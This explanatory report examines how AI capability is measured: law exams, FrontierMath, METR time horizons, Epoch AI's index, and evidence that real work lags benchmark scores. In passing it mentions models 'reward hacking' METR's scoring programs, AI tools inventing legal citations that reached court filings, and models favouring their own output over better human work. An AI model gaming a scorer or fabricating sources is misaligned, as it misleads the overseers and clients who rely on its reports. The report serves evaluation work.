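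AI models have improved less steadily on exams that ask for written answers. Professors at the University of Maryland have given several OpenAI models their own law school finals and graded the answers on the same curve as their students'. GPT-4-turbo's answers would have earned between B+ and D. Three semesters later, in spring 2025, the reasoning model o3 got three A+s, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025). In spring 2026, the professors tried GPT-5.5 with a higher reasoning setting, and its grades ran from A+ to B+. They called this performance good but far short of superhuman, and found that GPT-5.5 did worse than o3 on some measures, in TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026).

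The ceiling at A+ only partly explains the result, because GPT-5.5 still fell short of the top grade in most of the exams. With so few exams, luck could also hide a modest gain. OpenAI has released several stronger models since, so the result is weak evidence of a lasting plateau. But it shows that models can improve rapidly on other tests for a year without getting higher grades for their essays.

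Results from other countries show a similar split between choosing answers and writing them. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores on four Indian legal exams with objective questions. Five lawyers also marked written answers from the exam for advocates who file cases in India's Supreme Court. Over three papers, all five gave the human answers a higher total than Gemini's, by 9 to 50 points. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) reports that a specially trained model passed the multiple-choice part of Japan's bar exam in its original format, but leaves the essays for later work.

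### What the exam leaves out

The bar exam tests a sample of a lawyer's knowledge of general legal rules, and the ability to apply them to a short set of facts in writing. Martínez points out that its content does not match the law of any particular state, and that practising lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions. He considers the essays, where GPT-4 ranked lowest, closer to lawyers' daily work.

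A narrow exam can still be a reasonable filter for people. Someone who passes the bar has usually spent three years at law school, and can probably also call a client, notice that a document is missing and ask a colleague for help. A model's pass gives no such assurance about abilities the exam doesn't measure, because the model acquired its knowledge differently.

American examiners have decided to test more skills. Ten jurisdictions gave a replacement exam, the NextGen, for the first time in July 2026. NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) lists the seven skills it covers, which include legal research, investigation, advising clients and negotiation. The GPT-4 result provides no evidence about most of these skills.

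A model that passes the bar exam can still do badly on tests built from lawyers' own tasks. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the further training of frontier models, includes one such test, which researchers designed with legal experts. The model reads a passage from a judge's opinion and a passage the judge cited, then decides whether the citation supports the point directly, supports it indirectly or contradicts it. Lawyers make this check whenever they rely on a case. GPT-4, which had comfortably passed the bar exam, scored 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect, barely better than the score of about 0.3 expected from guessing. Newer models may do much better, but a buyer would need to see their results on this kind of task, because a bar exam score would not reveal the weakness.

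A more basic failure is citing a case that doesn't exist. Katz and colleagues warned that GPT-4 might invent sources, and recommended keeping a person involved in any real use. Three months after GPT-4's release, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. The problem continued with later models. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The claimant had used AI tools for research, and his solicitor had relied on the results.

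The bar exam could hardly have predicted this, because its multiple-choice part requires no citations and its performance test includes all the sources candidates need. A legal department that buys an AI tool therefore has to measure this risk itself, for example by running the tool on closed files and looking up every case it cites. It should also count the hours this takes.

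## How is the pace of improvement measured?

Most single tests, like the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, soon become too easy to show how fast models are improving, so researchers need a scale that stays useful over several years. Two prominent attempts are METR's time horizon, which compares models by the length of task they can complete, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks. By METR's latest estimate, time horizons are growing about tenfold a year. That growth rate is more reliable than the horizon METR reports for any single model, but it applies mainly to software tasks.

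### A hard test that lasted 14 months

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its research-level section. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as henry reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also gives scores of 99.9% and 100% on two other benchmarks.

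In the months between, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the later GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

Part of the rise after that came from repairs to the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. About 40% of the original problems were therefore faulty, and a model that solved every sound one might have scored only about 60%. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 38% is about 63% of that limit. Astra scored 60 points higher than GPT-5.4 Pro, but perhaps 25 of those points came from the repairs rather than from a better model.

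OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems gave GPT-5.4 Pro no visible advantage. The company paid for the benchmark and could see 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, but the model solved 25% of those and 55% of the problems that Epoch AI kept private.

Astra's score is consistent with 40 right answers out of 41, so later models can improve on it by only one problem. A chart of Tier 4 alone would therefore show a steep climb for 14 months and then a flat line, regardless of how fast AI was improving.

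### How METR measures a time horizon

Measuring tasks by how long they take people gives a much longer scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks that take people from one second to 30 hours. Picking out which of four files contains a certain kind of program takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input to a chemistry simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

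To get these times, METR hired people who worked in software, machine learning or cybersecurity and had about five years' experience on average. It recorded more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. About half of the attempts at the longer tasks failed, and METR left those out of the calculation. It averaged the rest with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no usable measurement.

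Each model then attempted each task about eight times as an agent, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Models tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer. METR describes this decline with an S-shaped curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. METR writes the same formula with logarithms, which turn every doubling into an equal step, so one minute is as far from two minutes as one hour is from two hours.

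Suppose an imaginary model tries ten tasks at each of five lengths, eight times each. That gives 80 runs at every length.

| Human time | Successes in 80 runs | Observed rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 74 | 93% | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 67 | 84% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 37 | 46% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 18 | 23% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 5% | 6% |

A computer searches for the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely. For these results, h comes out at almost exactly 60 minutes and β at 1, so the model's 50% horizon is one hour. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve:

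80% horizon = h × (1 ÷ 4)^(1 ÷ β)

If the 50% horizon is one hour and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. With the same 50% horizon but β at 0.5, success would fall more gradually as tasks got longer, and the 80% horizon would be less than four minutes.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is large for real models too. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour. The shorter figure is more useful to an office that can't redo half of its tasks.

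The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date and draw the best-fitting line of steady growth. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes.

All this takes METR at least one to two weeks for each new model, partly because staff must check for "reward hacks", in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the job. METR also skips some models, so its chart isn't a complete list of the best ones.

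### What a horizon does not mean

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are a person's working time, though people often take them to mean how long a model can work alone. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent could also run all night and fail at a task that takes a person ten minutes.

A model with a given 50% horizon can succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR examined its results. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that in METR's public data, all of a model's runs on a given task have the same outcome 83% of the time. Running a failed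 task again is therefore often a waste of money, and an office would do better to find out which of its tasks the model can do.

METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each do one. A long task in METR's sense is more like repairing a complicated system in which each fix reveals a new fault.

Kwa and colleagues also measured how much slower newcomers to a project are. They gave some of METR's own programming jobs to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A job that takes a newcomer two hours might therefore take an experienced colleague less than half an hour.

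METR has no figure for institutions that need a model that almost never fails. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

### Three estimates of the doubling time

METR's estimate of the doubling time has fallen by almost half since March 2025. A seven-month doubling time means 1.7 doublings a year, or about 3.3-fold annual growth (2 to the power of 1.7).

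| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| November 2026 | Public models up to that month | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The seven-month figure Chaudhry gave federal buyers matches the first row. Kwa and colleagues estimated it more precisely at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They got that interval by repeating the calculation 10,000 times on randomly redrawn sets of tasks and runs.

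Some of the apparent acceleration in the table comes from changes in measurement. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the source of the second row, changed both the tasks and the starting date. It enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. For mostly the same models, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days with the old tasks (growth of 4.6 times a year) to 131 days with the new ones (7 times a year). Two early versions of GPT-4 did worse on the new tasks than on the old, and GPT-5 did better, so the line between them became steeper.

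When METR calculated the trend from 2019 onward, the new tasks made almost no difference, and the doubling time stayed at about 196 days. When it calculated the trend from 2024 onward, the doubling time was only 89 days, which would mean growth of 17 times a year. All these figures come from the same announcement, so a supplier could choose the one that suited its sales pitch and still quote METR accurately.

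The third row comes from Kinniment and colleagues, who found that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour, so this is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The comparison is rough because the two horizons come from different tasks, but it supports a doubling time well below seven months.

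Progress on this kind of work has therefore probably sped up since 2023 or 2024. Kwa and colleagues had noticed that o3 was above the long-run trend, and Epoch AI's separate finding of faster progress also supports this. But Epoch AI did not see the same speed-up on WeirdML, a benchmark where models write machine-learning programs without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their recent training on that sort of work, though it also had too little early data to be sure.

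### How far to trust the numbers

Estimates of a single model's horizon can be very uncertain. In February 2026, METR published a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In early March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made all the curves slightly too shallow, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

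The interval is so wide because METR had few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. None takes more than 30 hours. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, there is little evidence of where it would start to fail. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. Time horizons had run into the same problem as FrontierMath, and METR responded with the new tasks in November.

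METR also published a note in March 2026 on how much its results depend on choices in the analysis. In one test, it altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record. Occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, so it extended further into the long tasks, where there are few results to constrain it. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

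A handful of tasks can also change the measured time horizon. METR keeps most of its tasks secret, and when it used only the secret ones, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from about 12 hours to just over 7. Public tasks in machine-learning research accounted for nearly all of the difference. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how few long tasks there are.

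Errors in the human times are harder to deal with. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that correcting for this noise might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR ignores people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting those failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. It is therefore unclear whether METR's published horizons are too high or too low overall.

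Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on METR's chart are equally hard. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results from 26 models and estimated the shape of that relationship from the data instead. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases on the chart. Their method also predicted results on unseen tasks better than a standard version of METR's on all 12 accuracy scores they used.

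This weakens comparisons between older models more than it weakens the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and they found a nearly straight line outside the flat stretch. When they estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes, the chart looked almost identical to METR's. But they warn that difficulty may level off or jump again for tasks longer than 30 hours, which METR's formula would not reveal.

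The doubling time is much more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler found that it changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, while a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Suppose METR reports horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours for three successive models, and the true values are 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours. The reported horizons are badly wrong, but the doubling time is unaffected because each horizon is still double the one before. Kwa and colleagues also trust the trend more than any single horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's horizon.

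An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. ErnestScribbler suspects METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked for the data to test this. If METR did, it underestimates how long the long tasks take, and horizons have grown faster than it reports.

The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more than any of these adjustments. METR's change of tasks cut it by a fifth. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in widely used software, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks over the same period. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the method to mathematical programming puzzles, and cautions that the resulting horizons summarise one benchmark and are not universal constants. A planner should likewise treat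 METR's doubling time as a growth rate for well-defined software work.

### Combining many benchmarks into one scale

An index can cover a wider range of work than METR's tasks do, but it is hard to build because models have taken different tests. Developers rarely run old, easy benchmarks on their new models, and many old models have no results on new benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adapts a solution from educational testing. If two classes sit different exams but a few pupils sit both, an examiner can use those pupils' marks to work out which exam is harder, and then compare everyone else.

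Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses this approach to place models on one scale. It draws on 59 benchmarks and gives values for 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula that links them:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The letter e stands for a constant of about 2.72. Each model has one capability value, which is its place on the index. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which sets how quickly scores rise around that point. A computer estimates all these values together from the models' benchmark scores.

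Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports index values for two recent models, and the last two rows below apply the formula to those values.

| Index value | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
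|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 164 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 82% | 98% |
| 166 (GPT-6 Astra) | 84% | 99% |

ARC-AGI separates models well when they score between 140 and 150 on Epoch AI's index, but models at 164 are close to the maximum ARC-AGI score. On WeirdML, they can still improve. The index can remain useful as models max out individual benchmarks, if Epoch AI keeps adding harder ones.

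Only the differences between index values are meaningful, because Epoch AI set the scale by arbitrarily assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a 10-point gain is, in theory, equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That relies on the S-shaped curve, so Lewis's objection that other curves fit the data equally well applies here too.

Epoch AI also gives a rough conversion from index points to time horizons. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon. GPT-6 Astra scores 16 points higher than GPT-5, which came out about 13 months earlier. At that rate, horizons grew about ninefold between the two models, or nearly eightfold a year. This is close to METR's latest estimate but does not independently confirm it, because METR's time horizons are among the index's 59 benchmarks. The conversion rate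 may also have changed since the launch.

The index has weaknesses that matter to buyers. It uses each model's best score on a benchmark across different settings, including expensive ones a buyer may not pay for. Some scores come from the developers, who may publish only flattering ones or train their models for particular tests. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and uses independent results to limit selective reporting, but acknowledges that training for particular tests can inflate a model's index value. That value can also change when the model hasn't, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole scale when new results arrive.

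A single number also hides differences between kinds of work. Lee calculated separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A buyer who chose a programming tool by overall score in September 2026 would have picked GPT-6 Astra, the weaker of the two at software engineering.

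## How much of the gain in test scores carries over to real work?

Test scores are an uncertain guide to real work, and they usually overstate how well a model will do. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score almost the same on Epoch AI's index, but when Epoch AI's staff marked both models on tasks from their own jobs, Fable scored 17 points higher. At OpenAI, agents do about as well on researchers' everyday tasks as the best models did on METR's tests roughly a year earlier. Agents are improving at everyday work too, but the evidence on how fast is weaker.

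### Why tests flatter

Suppose a council's computer system prints the wrong expiry date on some parking permits. In a benchmark, an AI model would be given the faulty program and a description of the fault, and its repair would be checked automatically. At the council, the job starts when an angry resident complains. Someone has to find out which permits are wrong, trace the fault to a file from another department, ask who else relies on that file, and decide what to tell people who have already paid a fine. The benchmark covers only the repair in the middle of this job, after a person has worked out what the problem is.

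Automatic scoring also misses faults that a colleague would notice. METR (2026) studied this using SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software faults. According to The Decoder, four developers who maintain three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests. To account for maintainers' inconsistency, METR also had them judge human-written changes. According to daily.dev, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic score, and their reasons for rejecting changes included poor code quality and damage to other parts of the program.

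METR doesn't take this as a fundamental limit on what the agents could do. A human programmer would have read the reviewer's comments and tried again, but the agents had only one attempt. They also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found that some coding tests were written to check one particular repair, so they reject others that work.

### What reliability does to a long job

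GPT-5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes, but for an 80% chance the tasks must be as short as 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong). A manager who wants four jobs in five done properly should therefore plan to give GPT-5 tasks that would take a person no more than about 25 minutes.

Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a report takes an analyst 60 minutes to write, and checking an agent's version takes 10. If half the agent's reports are usable and the analyst rewrites the rest from scratch, the analyst spends an average of 10 + 30 = 40 minutes per report. If 80% are usable, the average falls to 22 minutes. But if checking takes 30 minutes, an agent with a 50% success rate saves no time, since 30 + 30 = 60.

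Long jobs are harder because errors accumulate. If a job has ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, and one failure ruins the result, the chance of finishing is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%.

| Success at each step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.5% | 95% |

A small gain on a benchmark can make a large difference to a longer job. If a job takes ten steps, raising an agent's success rate on each step from 95% to 99% cuts failed jobs from about 40 in 100 to about 10. This assumes that failures are independent and nobody corrects them. If a supervisor caught and fixed half the errors as they happened, the 95% agent would fail about 22 jobs in 100 instead of 40.

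Real jobs also mix steps that models do well with steps they do badly. If nine steps succeed 99% of the time and the tenth only 50%, the whole job succeeds 46% of the time. If the nine good steps improve to 99.9%, the job still succeeds just under 50% of the time. A supplier could truthfully report a tenfold cut in errors on nine of the ten steps, and the buyer would hardly notice. *On Jaggedness*, an essay about AI's uneven abilities, makes a similar argument about tasks done in sequence, but predicts that organisations will redesign jobs around the steps that AI does reliably. The council might, for instance, leave the phone calls to a clerk and give the agent everything else.

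### What agents finish at OpenAI

The most detailed workplace figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. It estimates how often coding agents completed tasks for OpenAI's own researchers without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results by how long the tasks would have taken a person.

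| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates vary widely between kinds of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. Both are technical jobs at the same company, so a buyer can't assume that an average success rate will apply to a particular task.

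OpenAI has to estimate success because most of this work has no answer key. In an earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company described using an AI agent to judge the outcome of each task and excluding tasks with uncertain results. It has since updated the method. According to the September report, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months.

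OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly despite the failures. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers also complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop" (careless output in bulk). Few institutions could use agents as intensively as OpenAI does. The median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400 at list prices, and agents ran for a combined total of about 46 hours per researcher per day.

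### Work that people have to judge

Epoch AI tested this more directly in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work, and staff marked the results by hand against the standard they would expect from an employee. No model reached that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 82%. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

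Some of the weaknesses would rarely show up on a benchmark with fixed answers. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a warning for any office that plans to have AI check AI, and it suggests OpenAI's automatic judge may be too generous.

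With an average of 82% and no task up to standard, the AI's work resembled a draft that is mostly right but not yet fit to send. Such a draft may save a good editor hours, but it is much less useful to an office where nobody can find what is wrong or missing. Epoch AI is a small research group with demanding standards, so its results probably apply more to analysis and writing than to routine administration.

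METR's November tests also included work of this kind. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The models did less well at designing new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of their designs useful. The designs have improved, though. According to Newsroom America, METR rated those of a year ago "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Presumably a design can be just above the bar and still not be one METR wants to use. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, because there are few results and each depends on an expert's opinion.

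### Do people work faster with AI?

An agent's success rate on tasks doesn't reliably show whether it helps its user or wastes their time. The best way to measure its effect is a randomised trial, which randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI. METR ran one in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

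That result describes tools that are now almost two years old, used by people who knew their projects very well, though people still quote it as a verdict on AI coding tools. In a follow-up that METR (2026) published in February, developers returning from the first trial were 18% faster with AI (with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and newly recruited developers were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Neither interval rules out a small slowdown.

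The follow-up probably understates the benefit, because developers had come to depend on the tools. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that some refused to join a study that would make them do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI would halve the time a developer needs for five of ten equally long tasks and not affect the other five, it would save a quarter of the total time. But if the developer keeps the first five out of the study, the measured saving is zero.

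Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If three agents work on three tasks for an hour while the developer checks on each, it is unclear how many minutes to count toward each task. METR believes the developers were probably faster with AI by late 2025, but can't say by how much, and is changing the study's design. Developers' own estimates don't settle the question either, because METR's first trial showed that they can be far off.

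An institution that wants to run its own trial should probably do so before its staff get used to the tools. Afterwards, few may agree to work without AI, and those who do may not be typical.

### Naam's case against the charts

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that time-horizon trends overstate AI's ability at work. He supports this by comparing two estimates of the 80% horizon. One converts models' scores on Epoch AI's index to METR's scale, and the other uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies.

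When Naam compares the same models, the first estimate is 33 times the second at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. The gap is larger when he uses the best model of 1 September 2026 for the first estimate. That model's converted horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. His figures imply that agents could handle jobs of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% reliability. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trends predict.

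Naam criticises benchmarks for leaving out the messiness of real work, and credits METR with recognising this. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original set.

A rough calculation from OpenAI's published success rates supports Naam's 12 minutes. METR's formula can be fitted to just two points. If every task is in the middle of its band, at 2.8 or 5.7 hours, the October figures give a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The 80% figure is unreliable because it extends the curve far below the shortest task in the data. But the calculation shows why Naam's ratios are so large. Success at OpenAI falls slowly as tasks get longer, from 46% to 35% when the length doubles, so only very short tasks reach 80%.

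### Which replies hold up

Naam lists three objections from critics, and OpenAI's own caution about its data provides a fourth.

One objection is that Epoch AI's index is the wrong starting point. This is partly right about the ratio of 133, because the 26.7 hours behind it was converted rather than measured, and it looks high. In METR's own tests in November, the best public models had a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours. The ratio that Kwa and colleagues found between the 50% and 80% horizons would then imply an 80% horizon of about 5 to 7 hours. That would be about 20 to 35 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is still a very large gap and close to Naam's ratio for matched models.

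The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. METR measures a task's length by how long it took people who completed it, so nearly all of its tasks are known to be possible. In real work, a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to pursue an idea that can't work. People also tend to delegate tasks they are stuck on. If a quarter of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would finish only 75% of them, so it would have no 80% horizon.

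Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of the tasks were impossible. If a quarter of the tasks in each band were, agents would have finished 61% of the feasible two-to-four-hour tasks in October instead of 46%. The table applies METR's formula to OpenAI's figures, assuming first that no tasks were impossible and then that a quarter in each band were.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
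| **Every task possible** | | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| **A quarter of tasks impossible** | | |
| 50% horizon | 1 hour 20 minutes | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 22 minutes | 58 minutes |

On the second assumption, the October gap between METR's tests and OpenAI's work shrinks to about sixfold at either success rate. Naam's ratios of 33 and above therefore depend heavily on few tasks being impossible. His general point still holds, because a sixfold gap is large and the figure of a quarter is only a guess.

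The hours may not be comparable either. METR times newcomers to a project, who can take many times as long as the staff who know it. If OpenAI's bands refer to its own researchers, an OpenAI "two-hour" task may be a much bigger job than a METR one, and this alone could account for much of the gap. Even so, METR's times would overstate the hours a buyer saves if its own experienced staff would have done the work faster.

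Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in Naam's data. Fable's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra in Epoch AI's test gives this some support, although Fable also fell short on every task. Anthropic's own measure, which includes some ratings supplied by Claude, is hard to compare. The Rundown AI reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision.

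METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence in October 2026 and found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of that, but it did not run a controlled experiment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Naam calls this irresponsible. Anthropic is also the company best placed to refute him, but it has not published the data that might do so.

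The last reply is that, as OpenAI cautions, its researchers may have given agents different tasks in October than in March. They may have learned what agents are bad at and stopped asking for it, which would raise the success rate without any improvement in the models. But the September report found that researchers were handing over more high-level and longer tasks as the year went on, which would hide some of the improvement. Sorting tasks by length only partly solves the problem, because one three-hour task can be much harder than another.

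### Level and growth

The charts estimate both how much AI can do now and how fast that is changing. Readers can judge these estimates separately, though Naam's title invites them to accept or reject the charts as a whole. If the gap between test scores and real work were constant, the charts would be wrong about the current level but right about the growth, as can happen with errors in METR's human times.

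Every source of evidence indicates that the level of AI performance is lower on real work than on tests. Maintainers rejected half the code that passed its tests, Epoch AI's staff accepted none of the work they marked, and OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October. The size of the gap depends on the kind of work, the reliability a buyer needs and how much help people give. A buyer should expect a much larger gap when errors have serious consequences than when a person can quickly check and correct a draft.

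The gap can be thought of as a delay. The estimate of 2 hours 13 minutes for OpenAI's agents in October 2026 is almost the same as METR's horizon for GPT-5, released in August 2025. If a quarter of the tasks were impossible, the estimate rises to 4 hours 50 minutes, close to Cotra's five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. Either way, results on real work at OpenAI are roughly a year behind test results. OpenAI's researchers are expert users with newer models and far bigger budgets than most people, so an ordinary office is probably further behind.

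There is less evidence on growth. OpenAI's success rates doubled or more in seven months. In the table, this means the 50% horizon doubles about every five months if all the tasks were possible, and in less than four months if a quarter were impossible. METR's latest doubling time for its tests is 3.6 months. The 80% horizon doubles in about five months if a quarter of the tasks were impossible, but it hardly grew if all were possible, which fits Naam's claim that progress has been slow. These estimates all depend on four percentages from one company, and a change in what researchers delegate could shift any of those percentages.

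The other evidence is also inconclusive. METR's merge study found weak signs that maintainers' acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores. Its judgement tasks show clear improvement over a year but don't establish how fast performance is improving. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* calls the gap between tidy and messy work one of the biggest unresolved questions in AI forecasting, and says some of the best attempts to measure it use simulated vending machines and a real café with an AI manager.

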